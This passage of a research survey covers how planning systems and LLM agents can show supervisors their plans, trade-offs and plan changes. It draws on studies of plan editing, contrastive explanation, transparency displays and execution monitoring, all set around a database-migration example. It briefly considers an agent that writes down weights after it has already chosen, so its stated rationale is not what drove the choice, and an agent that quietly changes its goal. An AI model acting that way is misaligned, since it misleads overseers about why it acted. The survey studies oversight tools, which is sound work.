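2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The observer knows none of these facts. The first alone is enough to explain the plan, because if Fetch must tuck its arm before moving, every plan must include the tuck and four steps is the minimum. The second alone would make things worse, because the observer would think that Fetch had to crouch before moving, see no crouch in the plan, and conclude that the plan couldn't work. The second and third together would also explain the plan, but that takes two corrections instead of one.

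The shortest explanation can also fail when the observer learns more. If the observer accepts the first fact and later finds the second in the robot's manual, the plan looks wrong again until someone supplies the third. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the observer learns about the remaining differences. The short kind is probably enough for a manager who approves one migration, but the longer kind may be better for a supervisor who works with the same system every day.

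In the migration example, the manager and the agent apply the same rules but have different beliefs about the facts. The manager believes that Thursday's automatic backup succeeded, so the planned backup seems like a waste of two hours. The agent's records show that Thursday's backup failed. The two may also differ on other details, such as the exact number of tables, but the agent needs to mention only the failed backup. The manager might then reply that a technician ran the backup again at noon, in which case the agent's information is out of date. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this kind of negotiation, in which the system changes its own model.

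The method depends on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the system knows what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as given but note that a real system would have to learn it. The second is that the person can find the best plan in her corrected model as reliably as the planner can, which is reasonable for a four-step plan involving a robot but doubtful for a 127-step plan involving a database.

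*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on maps of a collapsed building. In the first study, 22 students played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Most of the 12 students given no instruction about length marked every difference between the maps. Most of the 10 asked to be brief gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections, much as the algorithm does.

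In the second study, 27 people played the human commander. They judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best available, and could give up a few points to see an explanation. Those who asked for one chose correctly in the great majority of cases. This shows that people can understand explanations of this form, but it is weaker evidence that they can catch errors, since the robot's map was accurate and all of its routes could be followed. If an agent has the facts wrong, a short, clear correction from it could persuade a supervisor to give up a correct belief.

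A planner can also avoid the need to explain by choosing the plan that the person expects. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that weighs explaining its plan against choosing the expected one. It minimises the number of corrections plus α times the extra cost of the plan, where α sets how many corrections one unit of extra cost is worth. In the 2018 experiment, the robot's best routes cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one. Routes that matched the commander's outdated map needed none but cost 16, almost three times as much as the best. They also left the map uncorrected. The formula doesn't count this drawback, which matters to a supervisor who has to make the next decision with that map.

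### Plans that language models write

An LLM agent's plan has no formal preconditions or effects, so a program can't trace causal links through it or test it for landmarks. The usual display is the list of steps the agent writes before it starts. A task list is a plan the agent updates as it works, marking each item as waiting, under way or finished. In a plan mode, the agent proposes its plan and waits for a person to approve it before acting. The agent writes the subgoals in each case. With a task list, it usually also decides when to mark them as finished, so those marks are the agent's own claims, which a separate check may or may not support.

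*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how mainstream assistants handled plans in the first half of 2026, using GitHub Copilot and Gemini Deep Research as examples. The assistant drafted a plan in a chat, and the person reviewed it and asked for changes in words. This is easy to use, but each request goes back through the model. A manager who types "verify all forty tables" gets a new plan and has to check whether anything else in it has changed.

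Two research systems, Magentic-UI and Cocoa, let the person and the agent work on the plan together. According to He and colleagues, users of both can add, edit or remove steps themselves, so an edit to step 3 changes only step 3. Both show the plan as a linear list, which leaves out the dependencies between steps. If the manager deletes "back up" from such a list, the remaining steps look as sensible as before.

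He and colleagues built a prototype, AMBIPOM, that draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four specialised agents (for code, mathematics, web search or common sense), and each arrow carries the output of one box to the box that needs it. An arrow does for data roughly what a causal link does for facts. The boxes also show each subtask's status, inputs and outputs, and a log once it has run. A person can change the plan in ways that differ along three axes:

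- **Mode.** A structural edit changes boxes and arrows directly. A semantic edit describes the change in words and leaves the model to make it.
- **Scope.** Feedback can apply to the whole plan or to a part that the person has selected.
- **Level.** A low-level edit makes one change, such as deleting an arrow. A high-level edit combines several, such as splitting one box into two, and the model can help with it.

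Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory tried AMBIPOM and a simpler version of it. The simpler version allowed low-level edits and feedback on the whole plan, and AMBIPOM added high-level edits and feedback on selected parts. Participants received plans that could contain errors and had to correct them to answer questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Each person answered four questions with each version.

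AMBIPOM's extra tools did not produce the better answers that the researchers had predicted. Participants answered 71% of questions correctly with the simpler version (37 of 52) and 63% with AMBIPOM (33 of 52). A difference of four answers among thirteen people could easily be chance. Participants rated editing boxes and arrows as less mentally demanding with AMBIPOM, and they spent nearly the same time per question with both versions.

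How participants worked is more informative than their scores. Ten of the thirteen inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and let the failures guide them. They usually described large changes in words and fixed the details by hand. One participant compared asking for a new version of the whole plan to rolling dice. Over sessions lasting 70 to 171 minutes, the researchers saw participants check less and accept answers that merely looked plausible. Participants reported more trust in the model's help with splitting and merging than they had reported in language models at the start, but the two ratings came from different questions, so it is uncertain whether their trust rose.

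### What changes when a model revises a plan

He and colleagues also measured how well a model carries out a requested revision. They took 200 correct plans, damaged them in known ways to make 1,150 test cases, and gave the model an instruction that would undo the damage. For the mathematics problems, they then ran the repaired plans and checked the answers.

| How the model revised the plan | Revisions that gave a valid plan | Correct answers in mathematics, valid plans only |
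|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 100% | 84% |
| Rewrote the selected part, seeing only that part | 97.6% | 55% |
| Rewrote the selected part, seeing the whole plan | 98.6% | 66% |
| Wrote a list of edits for a program to apply | 78.8% | 55% |

The researchers tried the list of edits only on the mathematics problems, where it succeeded in 109 of 250 cases (44%) if invalid plans count as failures.

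When a step was missing, a model that rewrote the whole plan reached the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 13% for one that was given only the selected part. Giving the second model the rest of the plan raised its score to 38%. When the repair only involved rewording one step, all the methods did about equally well.

When the model rewrote the whole plan, it also altered up to 3% of the steps it should have left alone, depending on the type of repair. At that rate, a request to change one step of the 127-step migration could alter three or four others. The rest of the plan stayed the same when the model worked on a selected part. A list of edits would show the supervisor exactly what the model did, but this method failed most often. A better compromise is probably to let the model rewrite the whole plan and have an ordinary program mark every difference from the old version. One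 participant in the user study asked for this.

Both the prototype and the benchmark used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so their failure rates probably overstate how often today's agents fail. When He and colleagues asked three models to write plans for the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the program couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced only 5. They then had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, act as the user and try to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51 faulty plans. Rewriting the whole plan fixed 20 of them, and rewriting a selected part fixed one. The faults were often spread over several steps, and a person who can select only one region has to find the right one first.

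### How much detail to show

A manager who sees 127 steps may scroll past the switch, the one step that is hard to undo, but if she sees only four, she may approve a verification that checks almost nothing. People who write explanations don't reliably choose the right amount of detail for their readers. In the study with the maps, most of the students who had no instruction about length marked everything. The tiredness of participants in the AMBIPOM study suggests that a reader who gets everything may tire.

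A sensible default would keep landmarks and irreversible steps visible and collapse the rest of the tree until the supervisor expands it. An LLM agent has no landmarks to compute, so a person could write the list of required subgoals once and have a program check each new plan against it.

Both the short and full versions of a plan can also hide omissions. Suppose the migration plan counts records in only three of the forty tables. The four-line version still includes the word "verify". The full version has 53 steps instead of 127, and all 53 are correct, so the manager would have to notice that 74 are missing. She is much more likely to catch the error if the short version reads "verify (3 of 40 tables)".

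## How can a system show the trade-offs it made?

A plan lists what a system will do, but a trade-off also involves an option it rejected. Suppose the database manager reads "close the shop, copy the tables, verify, switch". Causal links can explain what each step is for, but the plan omits the alternative, a live copy made while the shop stays open. She can't tell whether the agent compared the two methods or never considered a live copy. To judge the choice, she needs to see the rejected option, how both options perform on every objective, and how much weight the agent gave each objective.

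### Weights, and the point where the choice changes

The earlier comparison of the two copying methods left out the risk of lost records. Suppose the agent now has fuller estimates. The offline copy needs a technician on site, which costs $400, and the live copy needs an hour of downtime for the last transfer.

| | Downtime | Spending | Chance of losing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copy | 6 hours | $400 | 0.1% |
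| Live copy | 1 hour | $900 | 0.5% |

Neither method is better on everything. A planner can still compare them by giving each objective a weight and adding up the results:

cost = *w*₁ × hours of downtime + *w*₂ × hundreds of dollars + *w*₃ × percentage points of risk

Say the weights are 1 for an hour, 1 for $100 and 10 for a percentage point of risk.

| | Downtime | Spending | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
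| Offline copy | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Live copy | 1 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Live minus offline | −5 | +5 | +4 | +4 |

The planner picks the offline copy because its total is 11, compared with 15 for the live copy. The bottom row shows that the live copy saves five points of downtime but adds five points of spending, so the difference in risk to the records decides the choice. A manager who saw only the totals might well guess that the offline copy won because it was cheaper.

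The supervisor may not know whether 1 is the right weight for an hour of downtime, and a threshold makes that easier to judge. If the weight is *w*, the offline copy costs 6*w* + 5 points and the live copy costs *w* + 14, so the two are equal at *w* = 1.8. One point is worth $100, so the live copy is the better choice if an hour of downtime costs the company more than $180.

The manager can use that figure without understanding points or weights. If the shop loses about $400 in profit for each hour it is closed, she knows that the agent has chosen the wrong method. If it loses $50, she doesn't need to know the exact price. The same calculation works for the other objectives. The weight on spending would have to fall from 1 to below 0.2 for the live copy to win. Changing only the weight on risk would not change the result as long as the weight stayed positive, because the two methods tie at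 10 points each without the risk.

### Options that a weighted sum never picks

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Renting extra capacity and then closing the shop for six hours anyway would cost $900 and carry the same 0.1% risk as the offline copy, so the offline copy dominates it and a display can leave it out. The options that no other option dominates form the *Pareto front*. Switching between these options always means giving something up, so a supervisor judging the trade-off should see all of them if they fit on the screen.

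A weighted sum can miss some plans that no other plan dominates. Suppose a mixed method copies the large tables live and closes the shop for the rest, with 4 hours of downtime, $700 of spending and a 0.35% risk. It has less downtime than the offline copy and is cheaper and safer than the live one, so neither dominates it. But the midpoint between the offline and live copies is 3.5 hours, $650 and 0.3%, and the mixed method is slightly worse on all three. Its weighted sum is therefore higher than the average of the other two, whatever the weights, so at least one of them will always rank above it.

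The manager might still want the mixed method, because it is the only one left if the shop can't close for more than five hours and the company's insurer won't accept a risk above 0.4%. A planner that reports only the option with the best weighted sum will never show her this method, even if it tries every possible set of weights.

### Asking for the other plan

A supervisor often already has an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation compares it with the planner's choice to answer the question "why this rather than that?" Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, describe XAI-PLAN, a program that produces this comparison by planning again. The user selects an action in the plan. The program works out which facts hold at that point, lists the other actions possible there, and lets the user choose one. The planner then makes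 a new plan that includes the chosen action, and the user can compare the two plans or ask about another action.

Trying an expert's alternative justifies the original plan if the alternative fails or is no better. The alternative may also be an improvement. Borgo and colleagues point out that planners can't be expected to find the best possible plan for problems involving time and quantities, so an expert's suggestion is worth trying.

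It is harder than it looks to make the planner try what the user meant. In their example, two trucks at the same depot have to deliver two packages to different places. The planner sends both trucks and finishes after 62 units of time. The user would like to keep one truck in reserve, and so asks why the first package doesn't go into the same truck as the second. Borgo and colleagues tried four ways of replanning:

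| How the program replans | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start, with the user's action required somewhere in the plan | The planner swaps the two packages and still sends both trucks |
| From the start, with the action required in a set period | The same swap |
| From the moment just after the user's action | One truck delivers both packages and finishes at 104 |
| Separately for the parts before and after the action | One truck delivers both packages, without leftover steps from the old plan |

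The swap follows the user's instruction exactly but doesn't answer the question, whereas planning from just after the action shows that keeping a truck in reserve adds 42 units of time. But this second method keeps every step before the action, even those the new plan doesn't need. When the researchers placed one driver far from the depot, the new plan still had him walk there and finished at time 186. Replanning the steps both before and after the action removed the walk and brought the finish time back to 104. However, replanning both parts can miss what the user meant if she changes an earlier step, and Borgo and colleagues leave open how a program could identify which circumstances matter to her.

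*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method, built as a separate program that can work with an existing planner. The program accepts a fixed set of questions, such as why an action is in the plan, why it comes before another, or why it falls outside a certain period. It turns each question into a constraint, and the planner solves the problem again with that constraint added. The program then checks that the new plan also works in the original model. This check matters in safety-critical work, where a company may have verified one model of its plant and would not accept an explanation that relied on a different one.

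Their warehouse example shows why the user has to see the alternative plan as well as how long it takes. A robot named Tom drives away from a shelf that holds a pallet awaiting delivery, and the user asks why he doesn't pick it up. The original plan takes 20.003 units of time, and the plan in which Tom picks up the pallet takes 23.504. But in the second plan Tom lifts the pallet, puts it straight back on the shelf and drives off, and the other robot delivers it as before. The extra 3.5 units come from this unnecessary step, so they don't show that Tom would take longer to deliver the pallet. Cashmore and colleagues suggest having the program detect such redundant actions and search again, but they doubt that anyone can rule them out in advance.

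The same thing could happen on Friday. If the manager asks why the agent isn't renting extra capacity, the planner could rent some, leave it idle and copy the data offline anyway, which would raise the cost by exactly the rent. If the display showed her only the new total, she would conclude that extra capacity wastes money, although the planner had never tried the live copy.

### Goals that can't all be met

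The manager may think in limits instead of prices. For example, she might set a maximum closure of two hours, a maximum spend of $500 and a maximum risk of 0.2%. None of the three copying methods meets all of these limits, and a message saying only that no plan meets them wouldn't help her decide which limit to relax.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses two definitions that can help a system show trade-offs between goals. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but that becomes achievable if any one of them is dropped. A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals that the user can give up to make the rest achievable, with none given up needlessly. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both need the evening, so they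 form a minimal unsolvable subset. Dinner alone is a minimal correction set, and so is the match, because giving up either one resolves the conflict. Giving up the shopping would not resolve it.

For the migration, a program can test the limits in pairs:

| Limits | Method that meets both |
|---|---|
| Two hours and $500 | None |
| Two hours and 0.2% risk | None |
| $500 and 0.2% risk | Offline copy |

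Each limit can be met by itself, so the first two rows are both minimal conflicts. The manager can resolve them by giving up the two-hour limit, which appears in both, or by giving up the other two limits. In general, a minimal correction set contains at least one goal from every conflict, and removing any goal from the set would leave a conflict unresolved.

This kind of explanation needs no weights and leaves the choice with the manager. However, it shows only which limits clash, and she also needs to know by how much. The offline copy overshoots the two-hour limit by four hours, and she would probably feel differently about an overshoot of ten minutes. The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a long list could produce an unreadable explanation.

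Several interfaces use this idea. In the tool from *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020), the user chooses which goals the next plan must achieve, and the planner treats the others as optional. If the chosen goals can't all be met, the user can ask why and see every minimal conflict among them. *RADAR-X* (2020) starts from an alternative plan that the user proposes. If the planner can't carry out the whole proposal, the interface can either show which of its actions conflict and ask the user to remove some, or show the largest parts that would still work and ask which the user prefers. Choosing among workable parts is probably easier for someone who doesn't know why the actions conflict.

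Fouilhé and colleagues put a language model between the user and the planner. The model translates the user's question into one of several formal types, an algorithm computes the conflicts, and the model puts the result into ordinary language. The answer therefore doesn't depend on the model's ability to plan, which the researchers consider unreliable for complex tasks. In a pilot study, people without training often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range, so the system now suggests questions.

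Translation adds a source of error. If the manager types "keep the shop open on Sunday" and the model records the goal as "finish before Sunday", the algorithm will correctly answer a question she didn't ask. The interface should show her the recorded goal in plain words next to the answer.

### Averages and learned estimates

Some planners handle actions with several possible outcomes, each with a probability. They usually compare plans by expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. To explain a choice, such a planner can take one objective at a time, find the best plan that improves it, and report how much worse that plan does on the other objectives. For the migration, it could report that the live copy would reduce expected downtime from six hours to one, but cost $500 more and raise the risk of lost records from 0.1% to 0.5%.

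The display should show the bad case and its probability along with the average, because an average can hide what a supervisor most wants to know. Suppose the live copy causes half an hour of downtime nine times out of ten, and five and a half hours the tenth time, when the last transfer fails. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1 hour. A manager who approved "1 hour" could face an unannounced closure almost as long as the planned one she had avoided.

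A neural network trained by reward normally produces a single number for each possible action and has no list of options to show. This number, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total future reward if the system takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on as usual. The engineers' reward for the migration would combine downtime, spending and risk, so the network's estimate would not show how much each one contributed.

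In *reward decomposition*, engineers train a separate estimate for each term of the reward, and the system chooses the action with the highest sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*<sub>downtime</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *Q*<sub>spending</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *Q*<sub>risk</sub>(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the estimates for downtime, spending and risk are −6, −4 and −1 for closing the shop, and −1, −9 and −5 for copying live. The system closes the shop because its total of −11 is higher than the −15 for copying live. Subtracting one set of estimates from the other gives the same explanation as before, that the differences in downtime and spending cancel out and the choice depends on risk.

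The parts add up to the total only if each is estimated on the assumption that the system will keep choosing by the total. If downtime were estimated as though the system would do everything possible from then on to avoid it, and spending as though the system would do everything possible to save money, both estimates would be too optimistic. Engineers also have to plan for separate estimates before training, because nobody can recover the parts from a single total afterwards.

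The result shows how the system made its choice, but the figures are still predictions. A network trained without examples of a live copy going wrong may put the live copy's risk at −0.5 instead of −5 and choose that copy. The report would then be accurate even though the decision was bad. The manager could still question the risk figure, whereas the total alone wouldn't show her that the mistake concerned risk.

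### What people do with weights and scores

Since 2023, a group at the University of Western Australia has published a series of experiments on a task much like the choice between the two copying methods. For each mission, participants choose between two uninhabited vehicles based on how soon each can arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it needs. The three factors have weights for each mission, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Symbols on a map show conditions, such as rain or traffic, that raise or lower a vehicle's scores.

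A program calculates the scores and usually recommends a vehicle. More detailed displays show the scores as bars and mark which conditions the program added or subtracted. The program sometimes overlooks a condition or gets its effect wrong, and a participant can catch these errors by comparing the bars with the map.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the scores and the recommendation. The 142 students each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no scores, another saw the final scores, and a third also saw how the program had calculated them. Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%. When they had a recommendation, participants who saw scores chose better than those who didn't, but scores made no detectable difference without a recommendation.

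Weak evidence suggests that information about a trade-off helps only when the system also recommends something. This conclusion rests on two separate comparisons that the researchers had planned in advance, but a direct test of whether the scores helped more with a recommendation than without one found no significant difference. Recommendations also made participants slightly worse at recognising when the program's information was wrong, from 94% correct to 93%. Participants may have looked at the scores a little less closely when the program had already recommended an option.

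The speed results are more useful to a designer. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average without scores, 19.9 seconds with final scores, and 15.7 seconds when the display also showed the calculation. Participants rated their workload lower with the calculation than with final scores alone. Gegoff and colleagues credit the graph's simple symbols. Checking a sum is probably also easier than working out how someone reached an unexplained total.

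Three companion papers tested whether such displays still help when other conditions change. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared a program that was 65% reliable with one that was 90% reliable. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) added a label showing the program's confidence in each recommendation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) let participants decide for each mission whether to open the fuller display.

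| Experiment | Participants | Correct advice accepted, simpler display → fuller display | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | 88% → 94% | No reliable change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024, without confidence labels | 64 | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 73 | 88% → 92% | No reliable change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | 88 | Reliable increase | No reliable change |

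In the 2023 row, participants also had to judge correctly whether the program's information was accurate before their acceptance counted.

The fuller display consistently helped people accept good advice but did almost nothing to help them reject bad advice. In the 2024 experiment, participants still followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations when the mistake was visible on the screen. The 2025 paper pools six of the group's experiments and finds the same pattern, along with a stronger general tendency to agree with the program. These results are more discouraging than those of Mercado and colleagues, whose participants also became better at rejecting wrong plans when the display included reasoning and projections.

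In the 2023 experiment, participants with the simpler display made less use of good advice when it came from the less reliable program. Showing the calculation removed that problem. But contrary to the researchers' hopes, among people who saw the calculation, those with the more reliable program rejected only 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 76% for those with the less reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people stop checking a program that is nearly always right. The database manager would be supervising such a program after a year of successful migrations.

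Confidence labels didn't help overall, even though they were accurate. The program was right 90% of the time when it was "highly" confident and 60% of the time when it was "somewhat" confident. Participants rejected more wrong advice when confidence was lower (74%, compared with 64% when it was higher), but they also rejected more good advice. The labels changed how willing participants were to agree with the program without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

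In two experiments, people who could choose whether to open the fuller display did so on 39% and 43% of missions, and made no better decisions than people with a fixed display. They opened it more often on missions they considered difficult, but no more often on missions where a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. About a fifth of participants never opened it. People may therefore not press a "show trade-offs" button when a decision matters most, so the display should open the comparison by itself when the stakes are high or the decision is hard to undo.

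The participants were mostly students who had learned the task that day, and they received feedback after every mission, which a real supervisor would rarely get. A more important limitation for trade-offs is that in all these experiments the weights were part of the mission and were always right. The program made mistakes only in the scores, so the results don't show whether people would notice that a system had given too little weight to something they cared about.

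### When nobody has written down the weights

An LLM agent can choose the offline copy without using any weights. The manager may have typed only "move the database this weekend and keep disruption low", leaving the model to decide whether six hours on Saturday night counts as low. It could write its assumptions above the plan: closing the shop overnight is acceptable, $900 is too much to spend, and no sale is running on Sunday. The manager can check these much faster than a 127-step plan, and researchers have tested an interface built around such a list. But like the list of steps, it can leave things out. If the model doesn't account for customers placing orders during a live copy, the list won't include an assumption about lost orders.

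The agent could also ask before it chooses. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for people who want a website but can't specify one in detail. It divides the project into a tree of topics and asks about one topic at a time. The user selects or ranks ready-made options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the system summarises the user's preferences and uses them to revise the remaining questions. It writes a requirements document only after it has covered every topic, and before any agent starts to program.

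Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 websites. For each one, they prepared a detailed document of what the user really wanted and gave it to a language model playing a user without technical knowledge. Another model then counted how many of the requirements appeared in the final document.

| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool that asked nothing | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
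|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The improvement of up to 54% that the paper highlights is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation, which had the weakest result in the table. Claude gained only about two percentage points over a coding tool that asked no questions. The benefit depends on the model, and all three models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones might infer more of a user's wishes from a short request.

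There is even less evidence from human users. One person without expertise tried the system on ten cases, and the documents matched the requirements better as that person answered more questions. A model playing a user has fixed requirements, because the researchers gave it a document that sets them out. The manager may not have decided how much an hour of downtime is worth until someone asks her, and she may get tired of answering. When Zhou and colleagues trained the system to avoid questions that users answered with "don't care", it needed fewer rounds of questions and its documents improved slightly.

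They also warn that the system may amplify an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes the questions that follow. If the manager says that cost matters and the agent takes this to mean that cost matters most, it may never offer her the live copy. If the agent showed her its summary of her preferences after each answer, she could correct it.

Thresholds can help an agent decide which questions to ask. If the manager has said that an hour of downtime costs between $50 and $150, her whole range is below the $180 threshold, so the offline copy is the better choice and the agent doesn't need a more exact figure. If her range is $100 to $300, it includes the threshold, so asking her for a more exact figure could change the plan.

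### When the stated weights are a guess

The totals of 11 and 15 depend on three weights that someone may have made up, though they look like measurements. A weight of 10 points for each percentage point of risk implies that losing the records would cost $100,000, since one percent of that is $1,000, or 10 points. The display should show the manager the weight as a dollar figure, because she might have a firm opinion about $100,000 but none about "10".

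If that figure is wrong, the threshold for downtime is wrong too. The live copy costs $500 more, raises the risk of losing the records by 0.4 percentage points and saves five hours of downtime. It is worth choosing when an hour of downtime costs more than ($500 + 0.004 × *L*) / 5, where *L* is the cost of losing the records.

| If losing the records would cost | The live copy is better once an hour of downtime costs more than |
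|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 |
| $100,000 | $180 |
| $1,000,000 | $900 |

A manager who knew only the $180 threshold could confidently overrule the agent because her shop loses $400 an hour. That would be a serious mistake if the records were worth a million dollars. A threshold for one weight is reliable only if the other weights are. If two weights are guesses, the display should show how the threshold for one changes with the other, as this table does, and name the person who set each figure.

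The planner scores every alternative plan with the same weights, so if the weight on customers' records is too low, every answer to the manager's "why not?" questions will have the same bias. Reward decomposition has the same weakness, because the engineers' weights are already in the reward. Showing conflicts between goals doesn't require weights, but a limit such as $500 may be just as much of a guess.

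With a symbolic planner, even guessed weights determine the choice, and changing them changes the plan predictably. An LLM agent may write down weights after it has settled on a method, in which case the table doesn't show why it chose that method. The manager can easily test this by telling the agent that downtime costs $250 an hour, which by its own figures makes the live copy better, and asking it to plan again from the beginning several times. If it keeps choosing the offline copy, the weights on her screen don't determine its choice.

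## How can a system show when and why it changes its plan?

Suppose the database manager approved the live copy on Friday. At 1:40 on Saturday night, the agent closes the shop for the last transfer, counts the records on both servers and finds that the new one has 212 fewer. Whatever it does next will differ from the plan she approved. To decide whether to step in that night, or to judge the change on Monday if she is asleep, she needs to know how far the agent has departed from that plan and why.

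### Four kinds of change

| Change | What the agent might do about the 212 records | What remains of Friday's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a step | Count again | All of it |
| Repair the plan | Copy the orders table again and check it | The method, the deadline and most of the steps |
| Replace the plan | Keep the shop closed and copy everything offline | The goal |
| Change the goal | Stay on the old server and postpone the move | Possibly nothing |

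A retry takes time but doesn't change anything the manager agreed to. A repair adds steps she hasn't seen, although the trade-off she approved still holds. Replacing the plan can reverse that trade-off. She accepted $900 of spending to keep the shop open, but now the company has spent the $900 and the shop is closed anyway. A change of goal is even more serious, because on Friday she checked whether the plan would have the new server running by Monday, and that check doesn't apply to a plan with a different goal. The agent could carry out its new goal without any errors, so it wouldn't trigger an alarm.

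This ranking measures how much of her approval still applies after a change, not how much damage the change can do. For example, if the agent retries the transfer of late orders when the first attempt had worked, some customers may receive two parcels.

Whether a change counts as repair or replacement also depends on the program. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) examines three programs that repair hierarchical plans. Two of them, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER, try to change as little of the task tree as possible. The third, REWRITE, keeps the actions already taken and accepts a new plan only if the designers' methods could have produced the whole sequence, including those actions. Suppose the live copy fails after 14 tables. The first two programs could switch to the offline method from there. REWRITE could not, because no method starts live and finishes offline. Its solutions may change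 more of the remaining plan, but a supervisor can always read the complete history as one task tree.

### The facts that the rest of the plan needs

Unexpected events happen on a busy server every few seconds, and most don't affect the migration. Execution monitoring, which compares expected and observed facts, therefore has to pick out the differences that matter. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) formally describes a method that dates back to 1972. Before the plan runs, a program annotates each step with the conditions under which the remaining steps will still reach the goal.

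The program works backward from the goal. If *R* is the set of facts needed after action *a*, and *a* deletes none of them, the set needed before it is

(*R* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*).

For the four-step version of the migration, this gives:

| Before this step | Facts that the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Back up | old server in use |
| Copy | backup exists, old server in use |
| Verify | copy exists, old server in use |
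| Switch | copy verified, old server in use |

During the run, the monitor searches this table from the bottom up for the latest step whose facts all hold. It runs that step, and requests a new plan only if no step qualifies.

When the count comes up short, "copy verified" is missing, so the agent cannot make the switch. Its next step depends on the other facts. If "copy exists" still holds despite the fault, so do the facts for "verify", and the agent counts again. It could repeat the count indefinitely if records really are missing. If the designer has made a failed count delete "copy exists" as well, the agent returns to "copy". If it also finds the backup damaged, it returns to "back up", and if the old server has failed, no row holds and it has to replan. In each case the display can show both the missing fact and what the agent will do next, without a language model to phrase it.

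The table also shows what such a monitor ignores. Suppose an overnight clean-up job deletes the backup after the copy is complete. The monitor ignores the loss because no remaining step needs the backup. But the loss matters to the manager, who is about to approve a switch that is hard to undo. A designer can correct this by making "backup exists" a precondition of the switch.

Checking a fact can also take a lot of time and computation, as when a system counts every record on two servers. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* bases the value of each check on how likely the result is to change the plan. The calculation uses the probability that the precondition fails, the loss from trying the action anyway and the value of the best alternative plan. A full count is probably worthwhile before the switch, because a failed precondition there could cause the company to lose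 its records, whereas a failed precondition for copying one table would cause a delay of a few minutes.

### Watching the options that the planner rejected

A plan can still work after it has stopped being the best one. Fritz and McIlraith therefore attach the alternatives to each step as well, including those that were impossible when the planner evaluated them. With each alternative, the program stores the conditions that would make it possible and a formula for its estimated cost. When a fact changes, the program re-evaluates these formulas instead of planning again. In simulated failures on standard planning problems, re-evaluation was on average about a hundred times as fast as replanning.

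With the weights from the earlier comparison, the offline copy scored 11 points and the live copy 15. An agent that had chosen the offline copy for its lower score would have reason to reconsider if the live copy's cost fell from $900 to below $500, because the live copy would then have the lower total. This revision trigger can be worked out from the trade-off table, so a display could list it on Friday as "reconsider if the live copy costs less than $500".

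If the current plan passes the test, it is certainly still the best under the model, but it may still be the best even if it fails, because a half-explored alternative can turn out worse than estimated. An accurate alert would therefore read "this plan may no longer be the best".

Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, had applied a related idea to changes that occur while a planner is still at work, which for a large military operation can take days. Their planner records why it made each decision and sets up a monitor for every fact that influenced one. Some of these monitors concern the current plan and others the options it was preferred to. A monitor that fires can suggest that the planner add steps, cut steps or jump to another option:

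| What changes | Suggested response | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the plan relied on becomes false | Add steps, or jump | The backup that the plan was going to reuse turns out to be unreadable |
| A fact the plan was going to achieve becomes true | Cut steps | A technician makes a backup at noon |
| A group that the plan must cover in full grows | Add steps, or jump | A developer creates a forty-first table |
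| An obstacle to a rejected option disappears | Jump | The supplier has extra capacity after all |

The third row is easy to overlook because nothing in the original plan has failed. In Veloso and colleagues' military example, the goal is to make a river impassable, so the plan has to destroy every bridge that troops could use. When someone discovers another bridge, all the existing steps still work, but the plan no longer achieves its goal.

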